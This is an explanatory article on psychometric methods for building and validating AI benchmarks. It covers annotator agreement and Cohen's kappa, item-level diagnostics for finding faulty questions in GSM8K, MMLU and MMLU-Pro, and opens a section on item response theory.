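# Psychometric methods for building and validating AI benchmarks

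## What expert review and annotator agreement show, and what they leave open

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks for testing artificial intelligence systems, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to many language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and compare the results. Psychometrics is the science of building tests and interpreting their scores. It developed around tests for people, such as school examinations, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires. Its central difficulty, which benchmarks share, is that testers cannot directly observe abilities such as a pupil's arithmetic skill or a language model's reasoning, so they have to infer them from answers.

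Benchmark builders mostly rely on two checks. Experts review the questions, and two or more people judge the same questions so that the builder can report how often they agree (inter-annotator agreement). Both checks are useful, but they concern the questions and the answer key, and a builder can complete them before any language model has answered a question.

Expert review and annotator agreement leave open the question of construct validity, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955 for attributes, such as personality, that no outside measure captures. Early work linking psychometrics and AI treated the tests as fixed and tried to improve the machines. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces this work to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests, and to a 2003 proposal for "psychometric AI", meaning systems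 that would excel at every established test of mental ability. Researchers in language technology did not begin to apply psychometric methods to their own test sets until 2016.

### The usual way to build a benchmark

The builder starts with a construct, the ability or tendency that the benchmark should measure, such as mathematical reasoning or harmlessness. The builder then assembles items, each of which is a scored question or task with its answer key or scoring rule. Experts read the items and remove those that are ambiguous, wrong or irrelevant. For some or all of the items, the builder also collects a second opinion and computes agreement. Finally, the builder runs a few models and publishes the items with a table of average scores, and other people start to use the benchmark.

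Benchmark builders vary in how carefully they take these steps. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts code 445 benchmark articles from leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. Of these articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts. About 43% of the benchmarks contained new handwritten items, a similar share reused items from earlier benchmarks, and 31% contained items generated by a language model (many did more than one of these). Builders took all their items from readily available data in 12.3% of cases, and some of their items in another 27.0%. Such data can limit what a benchmark measures. An examination that forbids calculators, for instance, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so results on a benchmark that borrows its questions cannot predict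 how models handle larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured its construct.

GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, is an example of these steps done relatively well. Its developers wrote new problems, had human annotators test them before release, and described the construct as informal reasoning with basic arithmetic. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable with treating its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general, because the developers themselves attribute its difficulty to a mix of reasoning and reading comprehension.

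The order of the review steps also matters. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continual training of frontier models, recommends that experts label items independently before discussing them, and that the discussion after the main round cover only selected items. This is because one persuasive colleague can bring the whole group into agreement, and such agreement provides little information about the items.

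### What a score should reflect

The field uses "model" in two senses. Here, "model" means a language model that takes the test, and "statistical model" means a mathematical description of the data. The test results from several models form a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell holds that model's score on that item. In this invented example, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

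| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Builders often publish only each model's total score, usually as a percentage. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for also publishing the result on each item. The full results form a matrix with a row for each model and a column for each item, and these matrices tend to have few rows and many columns. Among the examples in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice examination across many subjects, has 48 rows and 12,257 columns. SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software faults, has 134 rows and 500 columns. A large human examination has the opposite shape, with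 thousands of people and perhaps a few dozen questions. In tasks that take many steps, a row represents a model plus its scaffold, the surrounding software that handles tools and recovers from errors, so some of the "ability" in that row belongs to the scaffold.

A latent ability, written θ (theta), is the unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from a row of the matrix. The construct is an idea and θ is a number, and whether the number stands for the idea is a separate matter. Many statistical models rest on two assumptions about θ. Unidimensionality is the assumption that one latent ability accounts for the responses. Local independence is the assumption that, once latent ability is known, success on one item says nothing about success on another. In symbols, for two items with scores Y₁ and Y₂:

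P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₂ = 1 | θ) = P(Y₁ = 1 | θ) × P(Y₂ = 1 | θ)

Suppose models at a certain level of ability have a 0.6 chance of getting one item right and a 0.5 chance of getting another right. Under local independence, they should get both right 30% of the time. If both items concern the same passage, and a model that understands the passage tends to get both right, the true figure might be 45%. The two items together then provide less information than two independent items would.

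Reliability is how far scores would stay the same if someone repeated the measurement under equally acceptable conditions. Validity is how far evidence supports the interpretation that people give to a score, so a benchmark is never valid or invalid in itself. GSM8K, for example, can support a claim about school word problems and fail to support one about logic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, adopts a stricter definition from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Sireci and Benítez (2023), in *Evidence for Test Validation*, prefer the broader definition because people need to justify the actions they take based on scores. The choice of definition matters less in practice than one might expect, because different causes can produce the same responses,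 and even someone who holds the causal definition has to gather evidence piece by piece.

A benchmark can be highly reliable without measuring the skill it is meant to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab gives the hypothetical example of a coding benchmark built from a popular tutorial site, where the top-scoring models are exactly those that had the site in their training data. The rankings stay nearly the same from run to run, but they measure memory for particular solutions.

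### Five kinds of evidence, and the part that experts supply

The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which the association publishes jointly with two other professional bodies, is the usual reference for what counts as evidence. It names five sources:

- Test content: whether the items represent the construct, without large gaps and without foreign matter.
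- Response processes: whether test-takers reach their answers in the way the construct implies, and whether human judges really apply the criteria in their instructions.
- Internal structure: whether the relationships among items fit the construct, for example whether items that should share one ability do rise and fall together.
- Relations to other variables: whether scores go along with other measures of the same thing, and less closely with measures of different things.
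- Consequences of testing: whether the use of the scores has the effects that its advocates promise, and whether any harm arises from a fault in the measurement.

Expert review supplies the evidence on content. It can be exacting when done well, though few AI benchmarks are reviewed as systematically as the adult reading tests in a study that Sireci and Benítez describe. Expert teachers rated more than a thousand test items on a six-point scale for how well each measured its stated objective. About 73% of the items reached a median rating of 4, and the rest were listed for revision or removal.

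Agreement figures provide a little evidence about response processes, but only those of the judges. Low agreement suggests that the judges read the instructions differently. Neither expert review nor annotator agreement can show internal structure or relations to other variables, because these depend on how test-takers respond. Sireci and Benítez report a comparison in which 178 students took two different test batteries. Reading scores on the two batteries correlated at 0.73 and mathematics scores at 0.67, while correlations between reading and mathematics across the batteries ran from 0.45 to 0.50. This pattern, which experts could not have found by reading the questions, is what one would expect if the tests measure two separate skills.

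### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same verdict, flatters them when one verdict is much more common than the other. The standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each person gave verdicts at random, in the proportions that person actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In an invented example, two reviewers judge whether each of 100 items is valid.

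| | Reviewer B: valid | Reviewer B: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: valid | 90 | 4 |
| Reviewer A: invalid | 4 | 2 |

The two reviewers agree on 92 of the 100 items, so observed agreement pₒ is 0.92. Each reviewer called 94 items valid and 6 invalid. By chance, both would say "valid" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both would say "invalid" with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036, so chance agreement pₑ is 0.8872. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.0328 / 0.1128, or about 0.29. If the 92 agreements had been split evenly, 46 on "valid" and 46 on "invalid", chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

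In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same answers under identical prompts. On one category they agreed most of the time because all three marked nearly every answer "false", but kappa was low because they chose different answers as the exceptions. The paper takes a kappa of 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement, which is only a convention.

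The kappa of 0.29 does not invalidate the raw agreement of 0.92. If 94 of the items really are valid, two competent reviewers will both say so, and kappa attributes much of that agreement to chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* makes this objection, and adds that people who are unsure do not simply guess in fixed proportions. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds the effect noticeable once one category covers more than about 60% of cases, and most pools of benchmark items are far more lopsided than that. The result also depends on the definition of chance agreement. The Brennan–Prediger version of kappa sets it at one divided by the number of categories, which gives 0.84 on the invented table above. Bean and colleagues reported a mean of 0.524 on this version when two people coded 46 of their articles. The most useful fact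 in the table may be that both reviewers objected to only 2 of the 10 items that drew any objection.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and for ordered or numerical scales. All of these coefficients treat annotators as the only source of variation, so they are special cases of a broader analysis of variance that can also include items and prompts.

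### From an agreed key to a claim about ability

People often pass from "the experts agree on the key" to "the score measures the construct" in a single step. Written out, the inference needs several premises:

1. Experts, working independently, agree on the answer to each item.
2. The answer on which they agree is correct.
3. The items together cover the construct.
4. On each item, models with more of the ability do better than models with less.
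5. One ability, the intended one, accounts for the differences in total score.
6. The total would come out much the same under other, equally acceptable prompts.

Therefore the total score measures the construct.

An agreement coefficient such as kappa is evidence about the first premise. Expert review supports the claim about coverage, to the extent that the experts know the field. The remaining premises can all be false even when kappa is 1.

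Annotator agreement leaves open whether the answer key is correct, because people with the same training and instructions can make the same mistake, and every agreement coefficient counts a shared mistake as agreement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) examined 91 conversations for which the majority verdict of human annotators on harmful intent differed from that of three language models. One cause was a systematic error by the annotators. A conversation could belong to several overlapping categories, but they filed it under a neighbouring category instead of judging it against the definition in front of them. Taking a majority vote does not remove this error, because most of the annotators make it.

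Replacing the people with language models does not remove shared errors either. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models checked a set of labels for mistakes. Only 2% of the invalid labels were caught by all 14 models, and 26% were missed by all of them. A common remedy is to recheck the items on which the models and the answer key disagree, and this does find faults. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 such records from a dataset of arguments about the minimum wage and traced a significant portion of the models' apparent errors to the annotators. In a few records, both the models and the annotators were wrong. But nobody reviewed the records on which they agreed, where a shared error would be found. The paper supposes that errors there are very rare, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

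Even with a perfect answer key, an item can fail to separate stronger models from weaker ones. In the invented response matrix, every model gets item 1 right, so that item contributes nothing to the ranking. Item 5 is worse, because the only model to get it right is the one that did worst on all the others. Two experts could still readily approve both items. MMLU-Pro went through expert review, yet *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* finds some items in it on which success has little to do with performance elsewhere, along with many that newer models find very easy. Easy items are fine for confirming that a model has mastered something basic, but they don't help rank models. How flawed items affect the ranking has to be measured. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an expert audit of benchmarks in Icelandic, acknowledges that it assessed the quality of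 the items and did not measure how much the flaws alter the comparison between models. Agreement among its annotators was also only questionable in three cases.

The premise that the items measure a single ability is harder to check. GSM8K problems draw on both reading and reasoning, and two models with equal totals may have lost their points for different reasons. Another example is bAbI, an older set of artificial reasoning tasks. One of its tasks gives facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", and the question is what Emily fears. Nobody could dispute the answer key. Yet when *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* grouped 1,000 of these items by how models performed on them, the items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, nearly all those with "wolf" another, and most of those with "mouse" or "cat" a third. The models seem to have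 differed partly in their tendency to answer with particular animals, which has little to do with deduction and is visible only in the response matrix.

Prompts raise a similar problem. The Stanford AIMS Lab writes the score of model i on item j as a sum:

Yᵢⱼ = λⱼθᵢ + γⱼNᵢ + zᵢⱼ

The first term is the contribution of the ability, where λⱼ measures how strongly the item depends on it. The last term is whatever is peculiar to that model on that item. The middle term is the contribution of a nuisance factor N, such as a model's sensitivity to the layout of the question or its preference for option A, where γⱼ measures how much the item exposes it. Because N affects many items, adding more items of the same kind does not average it away, and it can make scores look more reliable than they are. BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, has two prompt formats, "complete" and "instruct", and the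 Stanford AIMS Lab notes that the same model gets different scores on the same tasks in each. Even perfect agreement among experts on what correct code is would not establish which format, if either, gives the score that a user should care about.

Four families of methods address these questions with data from the models themselves. Item-level diagnostics show which items fail to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis show how many abilities underlie the scores and whether they fit the structure the builder intended. Item response theory places models and items on a common scale. Generalizability theory shows how much a score depends on the particular items, prompts and judges used.

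## Item-level diagnostics: finding questions that do not work

An item-level diagnostic is a number that describes one column of the response matrix, usually in relation to the other columns. For instance, it can show that an item is very easy, or that models that pass it do badly on the other items. Testers have used such diagnostics on human exams since at least the mid-twentieth century. The calculations are quick. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) needed about a minute for a benchmark of around 1,000 items. Collecting answers from enough models takes more resources.

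### Four statistics on a small matrix

Suppose six models answer five items. Items 1 to 4 are sound, but the answer key for item 5 marks a tempting mistake as correct. Only the three weakest models make that mistake, so they get the point and the three strongest do not.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
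| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The proportion correct, p, is the share of models that pass an item:

pⱼ = (number of models that pass item j) / (number of models tested)

For items with partial credit, p is the average share of the maximum score. Psychometricians call p the difficulty index, which is confusing because a high value means an easy item. A low value can mean a hard item, a wrong answer key or a grader that rejects right answers. On a multiple-choice item with four options, guessing gives 0.25, so a value well below that suggests something is drawing the models towards a particular wrong option. But p does not show which models pass, so it cannot distinguish item 3 from item 5, which both have p = 0.5 even though only one is faulty.

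The item–rest correlation supplies what p lacks. It is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, across models, between the score on an item, Xⱼ, and the total on all the other items, Rⱼ:

rⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, Rⱼ) / (SD(Xⱼ) × SD(Rⱼ))

For item 5, the rest scores of models A to F are 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Models that pass item 5 average 1.0 on the other items, and models that fail it average 3.67. The covariance is −0.667 and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.49, so the correlation is −0.667 / 0.745, or about −0.89. If item 5 stayed in the total, the correlation would be −0.78, because the item would be partly correlated with itself. In a benchmark of a thousand items, including the item in the total makes almost no difference.

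An item–rest correlation near zero means that success on the item is barely related to success on the rest of the test. A negative correlation means that weaker models do better on the item. A wrong answer key tends to produce this, as does ambiguous wording that stronger models read differently from the key's author. Very easy and very hard items cannot reach high values, a limitation that Truong and colleagues list among the known criticisms. If rest scores follow a bell curve, an item that perfectly separates stronger from weaker models reaches about 0.80 when half the models pass it, 0.58 when 90% pass it and 0.27 when 99% do. A correlation of 0.25 is therefore weak for an item that half the models pass but close to the maximum for one that 99% pass.

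The tetrachoric correlation is an attempt to remove this limit. Stata's *tetrachoric*, a manual entry for a statistics program, gives the assumption: behind each pair of right-or-wrong variables lie two continuous ones that jointly follow a normal distribution, and a score of 1 appears whenever the hidden variable passes a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation ρ between the hidden variables that would reproduce the observed results. It solves

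Φ₂(τⱼ, τₖ; ρ) = P(Xⱼ = 0 and Xₖ = 0)

where Φ₂ is the cumulative distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, and τⱼ is the threshold that puts the observed share of wrong answers on item j below it. Software has to find ρ by numerical search. A quick approximation appears in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.correlation* (2026):

r ≈ cos(π / (1 + √(AD / BC)))

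Here A is the number of models that pass both items, D is the number that fail both, and B and C are the numbers that pass only the first and only the second. Suppose 40 of 80 models pass both items, 20 fail both, 10 pass only the first and 10 pass only the second. Then AD / BC is 8, its square root is 2.83, and r is about 0.68. The ordinary correlation for the same table is 0.47.

To judge a single item, one averages its tetrachoric correlations with all the other items. A low or negative average has the same possible causes as a low or negative item–rest correlation. The tetrachoric estimate is unreliable when one of the four cells in a pair's two-by-two table is empty. In the six-model matrix every pair has an empty cell, so all the estimates are exactly +1 or −1, and they reflect the number of models more than the items. Empty cells are also a problem in real matrices, for items that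 nearly every model passes.

The Mokken scalability coefficient, H, compares an item's covariances with the largest they could be. Jane Loevinger proposed the idea in 1948, and Rob Mokken later built a method of test construction on it. For item j, summing over every other item k:

Hⱼ = Σₖ Cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) / Σₖ min{pⱼ(1 − pₖ), pₖ(1 − pⱼ)}

The denominator of H is the total covariance the item would have with the others if no model ever passed the harder item of a pair while failing the easier one. H is 1 when no model does this, near 0 when success on the item is unrelated to success on the others, and negative when models that pass the item tend to fail the others. For item 3, in units of 1/36, the covariances with items 1, 2, 4 and 5 are 3, 6, 6 and −9, which sum to 6. The largest possible values are 3, 6, 6 and 9, which sum to 24, so H is 6/24, or 0.25.

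| Item | p | Item–rest correlation | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.50 | −0.89 | −1.00 |

A common rule of thumb is that H should be at least 0.3. Item 3 is sound but falls below this because it shares a test with item 5. The same thing can happen with all of these statistics, because each one compares an item with the others in the test. Without item 5, the item–rest correlation of item 3 rises from 0.45 to 0.78. It therefore makes sense to remove or repair the worst items and recalculate before judging the borderline ones. Several versions of H are also in use. In an earlier draft of their paper, Truong and colleagues averaged the ratios for the separate pairs, which would give 0.50 for each of items 1 to 4. In the published paper, they use a standardised sum of the covariances and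 flag items below zero.

The draft also used Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of how consistently a set of items measures the same thing. With N items, an average covariance c̄ between items and an average item variance v̄:

α = N c̄ / (v̄ + (N − 1) c̄)

Alpha for the five invented items is 0.06, but it rises to 0.83 without item 5. If models A, B and C all gave the true answer to item 5, correcting the key changes its item–rest correlation from −0.89 to +0.89. The correction also breaks the tie between C and D, which had both scored 3, by raising C to 4 and lowering D to 2.

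### Why a negative correlation is a warning

In the example, the faulty item is known in advance, but with a real benchmark, inferring a fault from a negative correlation requires assumptions. Truong and colleagues derive theirs from most benchmark builders' existing practice of reporting one total or average score per model.

Suppose that the total is a sufficient statistic for ability. This is a technical term: someone who knows a model's total learns nothing more about its ability by seeing which items it passed. Now take two sets of answers with the same total, identical except that one has item j right and item k wrong, and the other has the reverse. Write pⱼ(θ) for the chance that a model of ability θ passes item j. Under local independence, the probability of the first set divided by that of the second is

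[pⱼ(θ) / (1 − pⱼ(θ))] ÷ [pₖ(θ) / (1 − pₖ(θ))]

If the two sets are equally informative about θ, this ratio cannot change with θ. The odds of passing item j must then be a fixed multiple of the odds of passing item k for weak and strong models alike, so items can differ only in difficulty. This is the Rasch model, the simplest statistical model in item response theory.

Local independence means that two items have no covariance among models with the same θ. Any covariance across the whole group of models must come from differences in θ, and it cannot be negative because a higher θ raises the chance of success on both items. For example, suppose weak models have a 0.5 chance of passing item j and a 0.2 chance of passing item k, while strong models have chances of 0.8 and 0.5 (the odds on j are four times those on k in both groups). With equal numbers of weak and strong models, the average chance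 of passing both items is (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.25. The product of the average chances for each item is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275, so the covariance is 0.25 − 0.2275 = 0.0225. For the same reason, every item correlates positively with the total score.

(The paper also contains a separate proof that the ability must be one-dimensional. That proof sets to 1 a term that should depend on the item difficulties, and taken literally it would make all items equally hard. The argument from swapped answers does not need it.)

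The sufficiency premise is hard to believe if taken strictly. People who publish an average may only mean to report the share of tasks that a model completed, without any theory of what explains it. Multiple-choice tests violate the premise. With four options, a very weak model has a 0.25 chance of answering correctly on both an easy item and a hard one, so the ratio of the odds on the two items is 1 at the bottom of the scale but changes for stronger models.

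The conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than the Rasch model does: a single ability underlies the items, local independence holds, and the chance of passing each item never falls as ability rises. Mokken's method makes exactly these assumptions. An item with a wrong key violates the last one, which is why the statistics can detect it. Doubts about sufficiency therefore do little to weaken the practical rule.

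Failures of local independence can make item diagnostics misleading. Suppose an automatic grader rejects any answer with decimal places. Models that tend to write "7.00" then lose points on every question about money, and those questions correlate positively with each other for a reason unrelated to arithmetic. Each of them looks sound. If there are enough of them, they make up much of the total score, and the items that really are sound begin to look odd.

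The derivation also applies to an unlimited population of models, but real studies use a sample. With 80 independent models, an item whose true correlation with the rest is 0.1 will have a negative sample correlation about 18% of the time. Language models that share training data and designs are not independent, so the real rate is probably higher.

A valid item can look broken if the remaining premise, that there is only one ability, is false. The same six-model matrix could come from a test in which items 1 to 4 are arithmetic problems in English and item 5 is a question in Thai with a correct key. Models D, E and F, which are poor at arithmetic, could come from a developer that trains mainly on Thai text. The item–rest correlation of item 5 would still be −0.89, because the matrix is unchanged, even though the item is valid.

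Truong and colleagues acknowledge this exception and work out when it arises. If each item j depends on several abilities with weights λⱼ, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the abilities across the tested models, then the sign of the covariance between items j and k is approximately the sign of λⱼᵀΣλₖ. When each item depends on a single, different ability, this reduces to the sign of the correlation between the two abilities. So correlations between items stay positive, even on a test of many abilities, if the abilities rise together among the tested models and having more of an ability never lowers the score on an item. Negative correlations can arise when the pool includes specialist models, or when more of some ability leads to a lower score on some items. A builder who then deletes every flagged item narrows the benchmark to whatever most of its items already measure.

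### How often the flagged items are really faulty

Truong and colleagues tested the method on responses from HELM, a public leaderboard on which many models answer the same items under standard conditions. For GSM8K, they had results from 90 models on 997 items. GSM8K-Platinum, an earlier revision of the benchmark, supplied a list of 88 items (8.8%) with ambiguous wording or a wrong key, although the paper elsewhere puts GSM8K's share of invalid items at about 5%. The researchers ranked the items from most to least suspicious separately by average tetrachoric correlation, scalability and correlation with the total, then counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would find by working down each list.

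All three did clearly better than two simpler methods: the variance of the models' results on an item, and Fleiss' kappa with the models treated as annotators. The simpler methods do worse because they ignore which models got an item right. In the six-model matrix, items 3 and 5 both split the models three against three, so they have the same variance and the same level of agreement, even though the strong models are on one side for item 3 and on the other for item 5.

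The three statistics ranked many faulty items near the top of their lists and far fewer further down. They flagged partly different items. A rule that selected items flagged by any one statistic caught more faults overall, while a rule that required all three found faults faster at first but then missed more. Some apparent false alarms were also real faults. Using the rankings, an expert found 16 invalid GSM8K items that the earlier revision had missed.

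Among the top 50 items on the GSM8K list, the share that proved faulty rose as the researchers added models, and it varied less between random selections of models. Including models from more developers also helped, as did including larger and newer models. The paper recommends using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, with a new pool every quarter.

A simulation in the draft by Truong and colleagues shows a different limit. It generated the answers of 100 artificial models to 200 items, with each item's discrimination (how sharply it separates strong from weak models) drawn at random between −1 and 1. Items with negative discrimination counted as faulty. Only the discrimination parameter of a fitted item response model found them, and every other method did about as well as chance. Comparing an item with the total score can work only if most of the items are sound, but drawing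 from this range makes roughly half of them faulty, and they cancel out the good ones in the total. The draft instead presents the result as proof that no detector suits all faults.

For the main study, the researchers extended the search to nine benchmarks. They ranked each benchmark's items by average tetrachoric correlation and gave the 50 most suspicious to a reviewer.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Reviewer of the 50 flagged items |
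|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | Psychologist specialising in mathematics tests |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
| MedQA | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two professionals |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two professionals |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | Native Thai speaker |
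| AIR-Bench (safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's authors |
| OpenBookQA | 91 | 500 | Check against public sources |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 79 | 565 | Check against public sources |

On the best of the nine benchmarks, 42 of the 50 flagged items were faulty, so the abstract's "up to 84%" is the highest precision achieved rather than a typical result. Precision also needs to be compared with the base rate, the share of all items that are faulty. On GSM8K, 50 items drawn at random would contain four or five of the 88 known faults. The base rate is unknown for the seven benchmarks that had no earlier systematic revision, because the reviewers looked only at flagged items. The response matrices for ThaiExam and AIR-Bench also include far fewer models than the paper recommends.

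A careful expert could have caught many of the faults by reading the questions. An econometrics item in MMLU begins "Consider an identical situation to that of question 21" but does not include question 21. In a GSM8K problem, a $20,000 car loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year, which gives $7,400, whereas a yearly loss of 21% of the remaining value leaves about $9,861.

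Other faults appear only when models answer the questions and software marks the answers. One GSM8K item asks for the cost of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The question is clear and the answer key, 7, is right, but the automatic grader accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00". In an AIR-Bench item that uses "bird" as slang for a woman, models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds scored better.

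Some verdicts are open to dispute. In one ThaiExam item, a doctor is running back to an emergency patient when the national anthem begins and everyone is expected to stand still. According to the key, the doctor should keep running but take a route where nobody will see. The reviewer classed the item as ambiguous because running by the quickest route is morally better. That seems right for a test of moral reasoning, but the item may be valid in a test of whether a model can give the answers Thai examiners expect, and its low correlation may reflect a second ability.

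Truong and colleagues also tested whether a language model could screen items before human review. They gave o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, the first 100 GSM8K items, each with its key and several graded answers from other models. o1 had to label each item valid or invalid. For invalid items, it also had to name the type of fault and justify the verdict in at most 15 words, so that a person would only need to check the reasoning. Human inspection found about 30 of the 100 items invalid: one ambiguous, one with a wrong key and 28 with grading faults. They report a precision of 98% for o1, but this cannot be precision as they define it, because with 30 invalid items a single false alarm would lower it to 97%. The figure may be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. That is still a good result, but nearly all the faults were of one kind, which the instructions described in detail.

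### MMLU and MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is a revision of MMLU designed to be harder and less noisy, with more wrong options per question, more careful selection and expert review. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* used proportion correct and the item–rest correlation to check whether it met those goals. The data were responses to 567 MMLU items from 66 models released before November 2023, and to 1,000 MMLU-Pro items from 72 models released after June 2024. The table groups the items by the share of models that answered them correctly.

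| Proportion correct | MMLU items | Mean item–rest correlation | MMLU-Pro items | Mean item–rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

At least 80% of the models passed each of 373 MMLU-Pro items, and the newest models as of late 2026 are much stronger than any in that pool. In the MMLU column, a quarter of the items had a proportion correct below 0.2, which is worse than guessing among four options, and success on these items was, on average, uncorrelated with success on other items. Some may be hard questions with a very attractive wrong answer, but wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

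The MMLU-Pro items separated strong from weak models better on average than the MMLU items in every band of difficulty. However, the difference in the middle band could be due to chance, and the top band has only two MMLU items. The result fits the designers' aim but cannot establish that they achieved it, because the two benchmarks were tested on different models. Correlations depend on how widely the tested models differ in ability, and the 2024 models tested on MMLU-Pro may have varied more than the 2023 models tested on MMLU.

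Expert review left some weak items in MMLU-Pro, and they are probably most common among the hardest items. The mean item–rest correlation for that group is 0.06, so many of its items likely have correlations at or below zero. The paper suggests ambiguity, a wrong answer key, irrelevant cues or a skill that few other items measure as possible causes, but the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which applies.

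One way to see what a low correlation means for a particular item is to sort the models into groups by their score on the rest of the test and plot the share of each group that passes the item. With six groups, the curve rose for an MMLU item with a correlation of 0.84. On two items with correlations near or below zero, some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse.

To test how much MMLU-Pro's item–rest correlations depend on the choice of models, the researchers enlarged the pool to 122 models from 17 developers and drew 1,000 random samples of 72. The item–rest correlations in the samples agreed closely with the original ones, with an average correlation of 0.97 across items. Leaving out all the models from any one developer also made little difference. Estimates for single items are less certain. The 90% interval around an item's item–rest correlation was 0.23 wide on average,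 so the true value for an item with an estimate of 0.05 could easily be on either side of zero. The ranking is therefore good enough for deciding which items to read first, but not for deleting items without reading them.

### Items that every model passes or fails

Of the 1,000 MMLU-Pro items, 22 had an undefined item–rest correlation because every model got the same score on them. When all models pass an item or all fail it, the item's standard deviation and its covariance with the rest score are both zero, so the correlation is zero divided by zero. Tetrachoric correlations and H are undefined for the same reason. If only one model fails an item, the correlation is defined but depends entirely on how that model did on the other items.

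An item can be faulty even when it has no correlation to report because every model failed it or every model passed it. Item 5 in the invented matrix was easy to catch because three weak models made the mistake that the key rewarded. If the key had instead contained a random typing error that no model reproduced, all six models would have failed the item, and no correlation would have revealed this worse fault. Items that all models pass can also be faulty. On one AIR-Bench item, about how a family restaurant in Mumbai might keep its accounts digitally, the grader passed any answer that mentioned consulting a professional, whatever else it contained.

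Items that all models pass or all models fail need a check that does not rely on differences between models. When all models fail an item, and strong models from different developers give the same answer that differs from the key, the key should be checked first, whereas scattered answers suggest a hard or unclear question. When all models pass an item, a builder can give the grader a deliberately wrong answer and see whether it passes. Adding weaker or stronger models may restore some variation. Item response theory can sometimes detect a wrong key from a ceiling on even the best models' success, but only if some models pass the item. A first reading by a language model is most useful for these items, as Truong and colleagues point out, because a model that can solve nearly every question on a benchmark is well placed to notice when the key is wrong.

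## Item response theory: placing models and questions on one scale

An item's proportion correct and item–rest correlation depend on which models took the test. If a builder adds stronger models, the proportion correct rises even though the item is the same. Similarly, a model's total score depends on how many easy and hard items the benchmark contains. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that try to separate the characteristics of the items from the ability of the models tested. Each IRT model gives an AI model's chance of passing an item as a function of the AI model's latent ability and a few numbers that describe the item.

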